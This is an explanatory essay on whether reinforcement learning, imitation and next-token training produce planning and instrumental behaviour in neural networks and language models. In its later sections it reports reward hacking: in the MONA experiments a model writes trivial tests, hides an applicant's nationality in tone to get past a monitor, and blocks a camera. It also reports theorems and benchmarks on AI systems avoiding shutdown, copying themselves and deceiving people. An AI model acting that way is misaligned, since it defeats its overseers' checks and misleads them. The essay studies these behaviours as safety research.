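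The search that supplies the network's training answers put an average of 93% of its tries on the correct move when it was run, so the training target didn't cause the error. A preference for safety is probably right in most games, but the network applied it in rare positions where it was wrong. Reaction and look-ahead can therefore exist in the same network and push its output toward different moves. Finding look-ahead inside a system doesn't establish how often it determines the output, and a system that makes a bad move may still have looked ahead.

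### How far the results reach

The Sokoban results are strong evidence that training on cumulative reward can produce look-ahead, but not that it generally does. In both Sokoban and chess, short-sighted moves do badly and the player can see the whole board. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that were especially likely to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position. If two reactions are enough to solve a task, nothing in the training favors learning anything more.

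The networks are also special because the DRC and the chess transformer both keep separate numbers for each square, which gives a plan an obvious place to develop and makes it easier for researchers to find. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that influenced behaviour in a Sokoban network without memory, but most of their other main findings didn't hold for that network. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a memoryless network and in a DRC that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

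None of these experiments examined the internals of DQN, the Atari player, so the case that it plans still rests on how it learned. If planning involves representing a later step, someone would have to check whether DQN does this.

### Checking a given system

Suppose an engineer trains a network on many versions of the coin-and-key world. Each version has a red key and a blue key, and the screen shows which box each key opens and what the boxes contain. The network can take only one key. To test whether it looks ahead, researchers could first try it on new, longer arrangements where some boxes contain further keys and simple rules of thumb pick the wrong key. Success would rule out the simplest explanations but wouldn't prove that the network looks ahead.

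They could then look for activity that predicts, before the system takes a key, which box it will open, and compare that prediction with one a probe makes from the screen alone. The decisive step would be to alter only the activity that represents the later choice. If they changed "red box" to "blue box" and the system took the other key, its choice of key would depend on which box it represented opening later. If it took the same key as before, the representation might be a by-product, or something else in the network might have outweighed it. To tell these apart, they could check whether the change made the other key more likely, and repeat the test in many arrangements to see how often changing the represented box changes which key the system takes.

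Showing that a system *doesn't* look ahead is harder than showing that it does. We can rule out lookahead in the two-row table by reading both rows. But a large network could represent its later steps in a form that a simple probe can't detect, so when researchers find nothing, the probe may have missed something. They could be more confident that the network doesn't look ahead if it also failed whenever rules of thumb gave the wrong answer, and if extra time never helped it even though it had the memory to use that time.

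## Can next-token prediction produce planning?

The chess network that looks ahead learned from the results of searches, so its training data already contained a planner's work. Language models first learn to copy text written by people, which is less orderly. A *language model* takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers train it on existing text with a penalty, or *loss*, of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token, so a lower probability means a larger penalty.

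Suppose the text is "She fetched the key and opened the box". If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.5 after "opened the", its loss on that word is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The model then predicts what comes after "box", even if it had given "door" a much higher probability, because its inputs come from the text and not from its own predictions.

### Guesses that change nothing

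Butlin argues that training on next-token prediction can't teach instrumental behaviour. During training, the model's predictions don't affect what it sees next, so it can't learn to exploit such an effect. The same is true of the image classifier AlexNet. Butlin thinks the way people use language models obscures this. To write a paragraph, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each output then affects the next input, and it would be useful to choose words for what they make possible later. But training did not give the model any incentive to learn to do this. Butlin says the model could learn this only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

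Some translation programs evaluate whole sequences. They use *beam search*, which follows several possible sentences at once and compares their total probabilities. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "A" has 0.4, but the best continuation after "The" has a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 after "A". The program then chooses the sentence beginning with "A", because its total probability is 0.36 rather than 0.30, even though "The" is the more likely first word. Butlin still doesn't count this as agency, because the program's output is the whole sentence and the program doesn't choose it for its effect on later inputs. He also allows that a language model might learn to do something similar internally, considering possibilities for the word after next in order to predict the next word better. In his view, that wouldn't be agency either.

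A similar argument starts from the fact that training scores every prediction immediately. A system that learns to fetch a key has to take a step that earns no reward, but a predictor never has to do this. Suppose a model could write an odd word that added 2 to its loss but led into a repetitive passage where the loss on each of the next 50 words was 0.1 lower. If training scored the model on text it wrote itself, the odd word would lower the total loss by 3. When the text is fixed, guessing the odd word doesn't change the words that follow, so it only adds 2 to the loss.

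The usual reply is that a predictor can still imitate people who plan. If a story is about a burglar who wants what is in the box, a model can more easily predict that she goes for the key if it works out what she needs. The burglar's plan then affects the model's output, although training never rewarded the model for carrying one out. If someone connects the model to a robot and has it continue the story, the robot may fetch a real key. Butlin would treat this like any other supervised copy of a planner and deny that the model acts. But the chess network shows that copying a planner can lead a network to look ahead, so the reply has some merit if the question is about what happens inside the system.

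### Preparing for later words

Butlin's argument concerns what the model outputs. In a transformer, the computation at one position in the text can affect later predictions whatever the output is, because attention heads pass numbers computed at that position to later ones. The loss on a later word therefore depends partly on the earlier computation, and training adjusts that computation to reduce the loss. This is a form of credit assignment, although it assigns credit to internal activity instead of to a word.

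Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a model's earlier activity might become useful later. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is no help to the present prediction but will help with a later one, and does so for that reason. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, whatever helps most with the present prediction also happens to be what later predictions need. To test which occurs, they trained models while blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier positions. Later positions could still use the earlier activity, but training no longer encouraged the model to prepare that activity for later use. If such a model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one must have been pre-caching.

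They first invented a task in which pre-caching ought to help. The model reads a sequence of random numbers, each with a marker. If the marker is 0, the right answer is the current number. If it is 1, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easy method is to compute sin(10x) for each number as it arrives and store the result in case a later answer needs it, even though it doesn't help with the current one. Otherwise, the model has to compute ten sines at once.

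| Chance that a marker is 1 | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with blocked adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always answered 0 would have a loss of 1.26, so the models with blocked adjustments learned little or nothing about the sums. The ordinary models learned to compute sines in advance, even when nine in ten would never be needed. Probes also found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's activity after its first layer, before any later position had used it.

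With real text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (a *parameter* is an adjustable number such as a weight) both ways. The average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with blocked adjustments. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. So the model with blocked adjustments kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, even though training hadn't adjusted the computation at those positions to help with later predictions. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where few earlier positions could have prepared anything useful, and worse after that.

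They also measured how much next-word accuracy the ordinary model loses by preparing for later words. They trained another model that could read the ordinary model's earlier activity but was optimized only to predict the next word. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparation apparently reduces GPT-2's next-word accuracy very little.

Larger models seem to prepare more. Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upward. This comparison is harder to interpret because they started from models that had already had ordinary training. A larger model may have had more preparation to lose, but it may also have needed longer to adjust to the new method. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation over longer distances.

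Next-token training can therefore reward preparation inside the network, but not writing one word to make a better word possible later. Whether this meets Butlin's condition depends on what counts as an output. If we counted the activity at each position as an output that later positions receive, training would be sensitive to its later effects. But that strains the meaning of "output", and Butlin presumably meant what the model writes.

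### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming is a good test of planning because the poet has to end the line on a particular sound, and the words before it should lead there naturally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a second network to separate the model's activity into *features*, each ideally standing for one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit".

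They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, such a change worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. Changing the later word changed the earlier ones, much as changing a represented box route in Sokoban changed what the network did before it reached the box.

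This is good evidence that the model sometimes looks ahead, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. It is weaker evidence that next-token prediction produces this ability, because Claude had further training after learning to predict text. Nobody outside Anthropic could examine the model, so other researchers have looked for similar planning in models that anyone can download.

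Next-token prediction could teach planning because anticipating a later word can immediately improve a model's predictions of the words before it. People who write couplets usually choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict those words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on a much simpler case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant", so anticipating "accountant" helps it predict "an". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

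Hanna and Ameisen found features for words like "accountant" before the model wrote the article. Turning them off made "an" less likely in sentences the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences it had got wrong. Even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models responded to this, so they seem to have part of the mechanism. But choosing "an" isn't much like fetching a key, because "an" is itself the correct next word, and choosing it doesn't make the model's current prediction any worse. Butlin explicitly allows that a model can look ahead to get the present word right, but doesn't count this as agency.

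### How early the rhyme takes effect

Whether smaller models plan their rhymes depends largely on the test. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it shows both *forward planning*, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and *backward planning*, in which the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to it. They don't consider it enough that the later word can be read from the model's activity.

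In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models met the first requirement. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' internal representation of the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. Without this intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time. But the new lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones did. The model seems to write most of the line largely independently of its ending, then retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line when the end is near. There were exceptions over short distances, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

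In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to its activity at a single token. The model usually produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

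They also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the last word and asked the model to finish the line without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made the rhyme somewhat predictable. Maar and colleagues tested models before and after instruction tuning, so some of this preparation probably comes from next-token training alone. But this result doesn't show that the model chose the ending at the start of the line, because a phrase like "in the" just before "night" could be enough to produce it.

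Steering at the last word of the first line also gives ambiguous evidence of planning. Suppose that word is "wing" and the researchers make the model treat it as "night". The model may end the next line with "light" because it reads the altered word when it reaches the end of that line, as it would if someone had edited the poem. Evidence of a plan at the line break would be harder to explain this way, because a line break has no sound to rhyme with.

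Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, more accurately in larger models. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it almost never did, although replacing the activity at the last word worked well. The activity at the line break in these models therefore contained information about the rhyme that they didn't use. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% interval: 48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is clear.

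A smaller Gemma model succeeded where the 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed, so size can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Architecture or training might affect how likely such a route is to form.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests small open models with the kind of intervention that Anthropic used. Across 8,640 lines, changing the activity at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. It nearly always changed the next token, but its influence faded before the end of the line. These models seem to choose the rhyme only when they write it. The paper suggests that planning at the line break may need a larger model, but it can't rule out that the small models store a plan in a form that its tools don't detect.

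These results conflict less than they appear to. Models with as few as a billion parameters seem to write lines that lead into the rhyme at least slightly. Only two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, have shown evidence of choosing the rhyme at the line break and then using it. This kind of planning may not extend far beyond poetry. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency.

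Some researchers doubt that a model could plan properly in this way, because it uses a fixed amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. Maar and colleagues grant that this limits language models, but point out that people also plan their speech with limited resources. They mention another case where a model may represent its conclusion early. When someone biases a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that leads to that answer. The model would then be choosing its stated reasons to fit the answer, over a much longer stretch of text than a line of verse.

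### Joining partial records

Imitation has another limitation, which shows up when no single example contains the whole plan. Suppose a system learns only from these three records of other people's attempts in the coin-and-key world:

| Starting state | Actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Take the coin | 1 |
| At the start | Fetch the key, drop it | 0 |
| Holding the key | Open the box | 10 |

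Q-learning can learn from these records without acting. The last record raises the value of opening the box to 10, so the best value with the key in hand is 10. The second record leads from the start to that state, so the value of fetching the key rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, although the only person who fetched it got nothing. Q-learning thus combines the first half of one record with the last half of another into a plan that nobody carried out.

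A model that learns to imitate people's actions would copy their mistakes along with their successes. Engineers can try to avoid this by also giving the model the total reward that followed each action, then asking for an action that goes with a high reward. In one example, the first choice is between a coin that gives a reward of 1 and a key to a box that gives 10. Once the model has the key, asking for 10 works, because a record shows someone opening the box. But no record of the first choice has a reward of 10. Those records link the coin with 1 and the key with 0, so if the model extends the pattern, asking for more reward will make it more likely to take the coin.

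Asking a model for a high reward can also lead to bad choices when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the starting state also offers a lottery ticket that pays 10 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing. With enough records, some people will have bought a ticket and won. A model asked for 10 will then buy a ticket, because everyone who got 10 from the starting state had bought one. On average the ticket is worth 0.1, less than the coin. Value learning avoids this mistake because its estimate of the ticket's value also includes the tickets that lost.

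A predictor can make up for the missing record in several ways. Its training data may include other text about keys opening boxes, and large language models are trained on a great deal of text. It may also treat the key as the same whoever picked it up. An imitator that uses only the present state would fetch the key half the time and then open the box half the time, so one attempt in four would earn 10. Engineers could add those attempts to the records and retrain it, but the system would then be learning from the results of its own actions, which is already close to reinforcement learning.

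A program can also use the predictor as an environment model and search through its predictions, combining the second record with the third. Butlin describes a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each thing it might say, evaluates the conversations that could follow, and chooses accordingly. He calls prediction a crucial step towards agency by this route, although the chatbot would also need to search and evaluate. Such a system would resemble R-Max with a language model in place of the table of transitions.

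Testing whether a language model joins records by itself requires facts that the model couldn't have already read. The records could describe invented objects, and no single record would run from the start to the largest reward. One copy of the model would learn by imitating the records and another by value learning, and both would then have to act from the start. If only the second reached the largest reward, the first probably couldn't join the records. If both reached it, the experimenter could require a plan that joins more records, since a model may be able to join two but not ten.

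### One reward for one reply

After next-token training, developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to give replies that people would rate highly. In the simplest form of such training, the model receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets one reward. The next prompt comes from a list and doesn't depend on the reply. If the whole reply counts as one action, this is a bandit problem, like choosing an advertisement for each new visitor to a website.

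Suppose each token is treated as an action, and a model asked for 17 × 24 receives a reward of 1 for a correct reply. The model is right 30% of the time when it answers at once, and 90% of the time when it first writes "17 × 20 = 340". Writing this step brings no reward in itself, but it raises the expected return from 0.3 to 0.9, so policy gradient training will make the step more common. The model learns to write the step because it helps produce a correct answer, just as a system learns to fetch a key for what it unlocks. Next-token training makes the step more likely only if similar steps appear in the training text.

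The difficulty is that both descriptions fit the same calculation. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln π(reply | prompt) = ln π(first token | prompt) + ln π(second token | prompt, first token) + …

The simplest policy gradient method updates the network by multiplying the gradient of the reply's log probability by the reward. The update is the same whether we treat the whole reply as one action or each token as an action. If Butlin says that the system learns instrumental behaviour only in the second case, his verdict depends on how we describe the system, not on how it is trained.

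Butlin's treatment of beam search suggests that he might regard the whole reply as the output, and so deny that this training is enough. The case for counting each token as an output is stronger. The model receives each token as input before it produces the next, and it may write a step whose result it then needs to read. Most people would also find it odd to say that someone who writes out a calculation has made only one decision. If each token counts as an output, the training meets his condition, although the environment is very small and contains only the model's own words.

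### Rewards after many tool calls

The ambiguity mostly disappears when a model learns to use tools. Suppose it has to repair a program and gets a reward only if the program works at the end. It can search the files, install a missing library, run the program and edit the code. After each *tool call*, it receives a result that it didn't write, such as an error message, and has to decide what to do next. Installing the library brings no reward, but the program can't run without it. Running the program early may bring no reward either, but the error message shows which line to edit.

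Here the model's outputs affect its later inputs even if we count a whole message as a single action. We can't treat all the messages as one long reply, because the model can't write the later ones until it receives the results of the earlier ones. Training that adjusts each message according to the final reward is sensitive to instrumental value in much the same way as Monte Carlo control.

Credit assignment may be very crude. The simplest method strengthens every call in a successful run, including useless ones, much as Friedberg's program did with its instructions. Correcting this could take a lot of data, and some useless calls may persist because they do little harm.

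Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that reinforcement learning might also encourage the kind of planning they looked for in couplets, but they didn't test this. In next-token training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still gets "an" as its next input, so it never has to continue from its mistake, as it would if it learned from its own outputs. A fairly direct test would be to give some copies of a model reinforcement learning on tasks where early words limit later ones, give other copies the same amount of extra next-token training, and compare the two groups on rhymes.

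### Which language models meet Butlin's conditions

It makes more sense to classify systems by how developers trained them than by whether companies call them agents. Butlin's first condition, that a system has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, is easy for any language model to meet. The second, sensitivity to instrumental value, separates them:

| Training | What the next input depends on | Sensitive to instrumental value? |
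|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on existing text | The text | No |
| Imitation of recorded tool use | The record | No |
| Reinforcement learning with one reward per reply | The tokens written so far, within a reply | Yes, if tokens count as outputs |
| Reinforcement learning over many tool calls | The results of earlier calls | Yes |

Many of the coding and research agents released in 2025 and 2026 probably belong at least partly in the last row. But nearly all began with next-token prediction, and much of their behavior may still come from it. A model might run a program before editing it because programmers in its training text did so, and reinforcement learning might have made this only slightly more common. On Butlin's account agency comes gradually, so a single model could be acting when it repairs a program and merely predicting when it writes a couplet.

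Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that systems built on language models are normal agents by any criterion. The model keeps no record between exchanges, may respond differently to the same prompt, can behave differently after a small change in wording, and interacts with the world only through text. These problems make it hard to rely on such a system, or even to say whether it is the same agent from one day to the next.

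The model's lack of memory and the randomness in its output matter less for Butlin's conditions. A program can include the conversation so far in the input, so the model doesn't need to remember it. Randomness makes early steps less valuable but not worthless, just as picking up a key is still useful for a system that sometimes drops it.

By Dung's standard, too, a model trained only on next-token prediction doesn't plan, while one trained by reinforcement learning over many tool calls has at least a minimal capacity to. Someone who thinks planning requires looking ahead might disagree about particular cases. They could count Gemma-3-27B as planning because it represents a rhyme at the line break and uses it at the end of the next line, whether or not its training rewarded choosing words for their later effects. And they could deny that a model plans when it installs a library before running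 a program, since it might have learned to do so only because it recognises the situation.

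## What changes when training counts only immediate reward

If systems learn instrumental value only through cumulative reward, a system trained on immediate reward alone should not act for the sake of later results. The coin-and-key example showed that this is true of Q-learning with γ at 0. But Dung claims only that cumulative reward is enough to produce sensitivity to instrumental value, so he could accept that other kinds of training might produce it too. Experiments with *myopic training*, which adjusts each step only for its immediate result, help show whether they do.

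### A game against one's earlier self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the prediction with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. In their version, the system plays against its own previous choice and receives these rewards:

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
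|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. A system that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating gives up 0.5 now to gain 1 on the next step, so it makes sense for any system with a discount factor γ above 0.5. With γ at 0, the system should always defect.

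A simple policy gradient method with γ at 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many copies of a system learn side by side and the training program regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best-performing fifth. Each copy still learned with γ at 0 and the same rewards, but when populations were large and the intervals between replacements were short, the copies often learned to cooperate.

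The outer loop of selection can restore cooperation because it acts on whole policies. A copy that keeps cooperating benefits from its earlier cooperation, and selection spreads that copy even if its own learning rule never gave it credit for those benefits. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a second policy gradient method that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

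Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it selected copies after every step, using only the latest reward. The latest reward still reflects the previous choice, since a steady cooperator earns 0 per step and a steady defector earns −0.5. A copy that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5, the highest reward, but only for one step.

These results don't refute the prediction if "training" means everything that shaped the system. The discount factor applied only to the inner learning rule, and the outer loop still favoured policies with good later results. An engineer who trains several networks with γ at 0 and keeps the one with the highest total reward is also selecting for later results, though more crudely. To tell whether a system's training was myopic, we therefore need to know both the discount factor and how the developers chose between versions.

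In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning system learned to cooperate most of the time, even with γ at 0 and no outer loop. The system began as if it had just cooperated, with one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −0.5. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

The system couldn't observe its previous choice, so its estimate for each action averaged over both rows of the table. It also tended to repeat its choices, so many defections followed defections and earned −0.5, while many cooperative choices followed cooperation and earned 0. This sometimes made the two actions look about equally good. The estimates attributed the effects of the previous choice to the current one, which reflects a failure of the Markov property rather than any foresight by the system. If the system had observed its previous choice, it would have compared rewards within each row, where defecting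 always earns more. Cooperation alone is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the instrumental value of cooperating.

### Changing the audience

Krueger and colleagues worried about systems that improve their results by changing their own future inputs, which they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by driving away users who are hard to predict.

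One experiment simulated a recommender trained by supervised learning to predict which article a user would choose. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them, so some change in the audience was inevitable. When an outer loop selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

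Selection among recommenders complicates Butlin's contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning. The recommender's own training gave it no credit for changing its audience, but selection could favour recommenders that had. If this outer loop of selection counts as part of the learning process, even a supervised learner may have some sensitivity to instrumental value.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among several environments, so that the benefits of each copy's choices went to another copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level without selection, although with ten copies and selection after every step, the copies still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It didn't work for the recommenders, perhaps because their audiences had become different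 from one another and each required different predictions.

### An overseer's judgement in place of later rewards

A purely myopic system would be useless for many tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep the useful behaviour. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each step for the sum of two rewards:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

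The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the system's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. In the coin-and-key world, an overseer who knew about the box could give fetching the key an approval of 9. Fetching the key would then earn 0 + 9 = 9 immediately, compared with 1 for the coin, so even a system with γ = 0 would learn to fetch the key.

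This resembles Minsky's remedy of rewarding subgoals. It also means that the overseer looks ahead instead of the system. If the overseer wrongly thought the box was empty and didn't approve of fetching the key, the system would take the coin, however often the box had held a prize. If someone did empty the box, the system would keep fetching the key until the overseer noticed.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that need an early step to set up a later reward. They showed formally that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control all later states and rewards, since these count towards its objective. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the results of the current step, including the approval. It might still learn to mislead the overseer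 about that step, but it has no incentive to prepare to mislead the overseer later.

### The same rewards with and without the future

The MONA experiments test the prediction fairly directly. In each comparison, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed credit from later rewards back to earlier steps.

In one environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, and a larger one for code that passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better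 code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that there would be something to improve, which makes the set-up rather artificial.

In another environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the data Farquhar and colleagues constructed, nationality always predicted the right decision, but checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the right decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and the identical finances of an English one with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its decisions became much less accurate. The swap made no difference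 to the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third environment was a small grid where the system had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera, the system could push in a second box and collect another reward of 1, which outweighed the penalty of 0.01 for each extra step. The researchers could vary the training horizon, which is the number of steps ahead over which training counted rewards. With accurate approval, a system trained with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. With inaccurate approval, systems trained with the shortest horizons often failed, but a somewhat longer horizon could still give good results without hacking.

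*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the released data, that a neural network in this environment hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

These results partly support the prediction. Writing an easy test or hiding a nationality paid off only at the next step, and the systems didn't learn to do either when training left out that payoff. But myopic training didn't remove all instrumental behaviour. The MONA models still prepared for their second step when the overseer rewarded the preparation, and a system can also learn useful preparations by imitation. Cumulative reward seems to matter most for teaching a system methods that nobody has shown it or approved in advance.

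### What foresight costs

Training with MONA sacrifices strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous AlphaGo move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so it would have been difficult to teach with MONA. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

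The loss in performance can be small if the overseer is good. Farquhar and colleagues proved that perfect approval leads to a policy as good as the best one from ordinary reinforcement learning. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the policy is at least as good as the expert's. But these proofs assume perfect training, and real approval will contain mistakes.

Trying to improve the approval by observing what happens after each step can bring later reward back into training. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision, then used the result as approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. At the extreme, an overseer who watched the whole episode and gave its total reward as approval would recreate ordinary reinforcement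 learning.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking. The best run had no hacking, but only 11.9% of cases showed the intended behaviour. Heath trained this system for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it had barely learned the task and had little chance to learn the hack. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe.

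MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. A myopic system can even begin a longer hack by accident if the first step earns a high immediate reward.

### Means that serve many ends

Some things are useful for very different purposes. Money can help both someone who wants to travel and someone who wants to stay at home, and a machine can do little for any goal once it is off. The *instrumental convergence* hypothesis is that capable systems, across a wide variety of goals, will therefore tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown.

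In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes. Suppose a system can go left into a corridor that leads to one room, or right into a corridor that leads to a choice of two. It stays in whichever room it enters. The three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the corridors have none. The best room is on the right in four of the six possible orders. Going right is therefore best in most orders, because it gives the system more options.

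Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal system could do on average across many reward functions. Their theorem covers cases where the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus others. In these cases, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other.

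If the discount factor γ is 0, the system compares only the rewards in the two corridors, so the number of exits does not affect its choice. Turner and colleagues note that, in this case, neither direction is more likely to be best if rewards are equally likely to fall on any state. This agrees with the prediction that instrumental preferences disappear when only immediate reward counts.

The result about shutdown assumes the opposite extreme, where the system maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown is then one state that the system can never leave, while staying on may let it reach many other states where it could remain. Under most arrangements of the rewards, one of those other states is better than shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most arrangements would make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even if the rewards had nothing to do with the game's usual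 score.

The theorems assume a finite environment and a policy that is already optimal. They also require certain symmetries between the available futures, and they weight every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random and could, for example, give shutdown the highest reward. More importantly for Dung, the theorems apply regardless of how a system came to have its policy. They cover both a Q-learning system that has found the best policy and a planner whose programmer supplied the model, so they can't show that learning from cumulative reward is necessary.

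### Measurements in language models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark has 76 tasks on behaviour such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. Comparing models could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning only if the models were otherwise alike.

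*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reduced this problem by using the benchmark on saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model's developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics. Another language model judged whether each reply showed instrumental behaviour.

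| Stage of training | Replies judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Much of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, and the final rate was lower than at any earlier stage. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end. These results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. The exact rates are uncertain, though, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of replies at the stage where the rate peaked. Some prompts also come close to requesting the behaviour, such as one that asks the model to include steps people might not notice.

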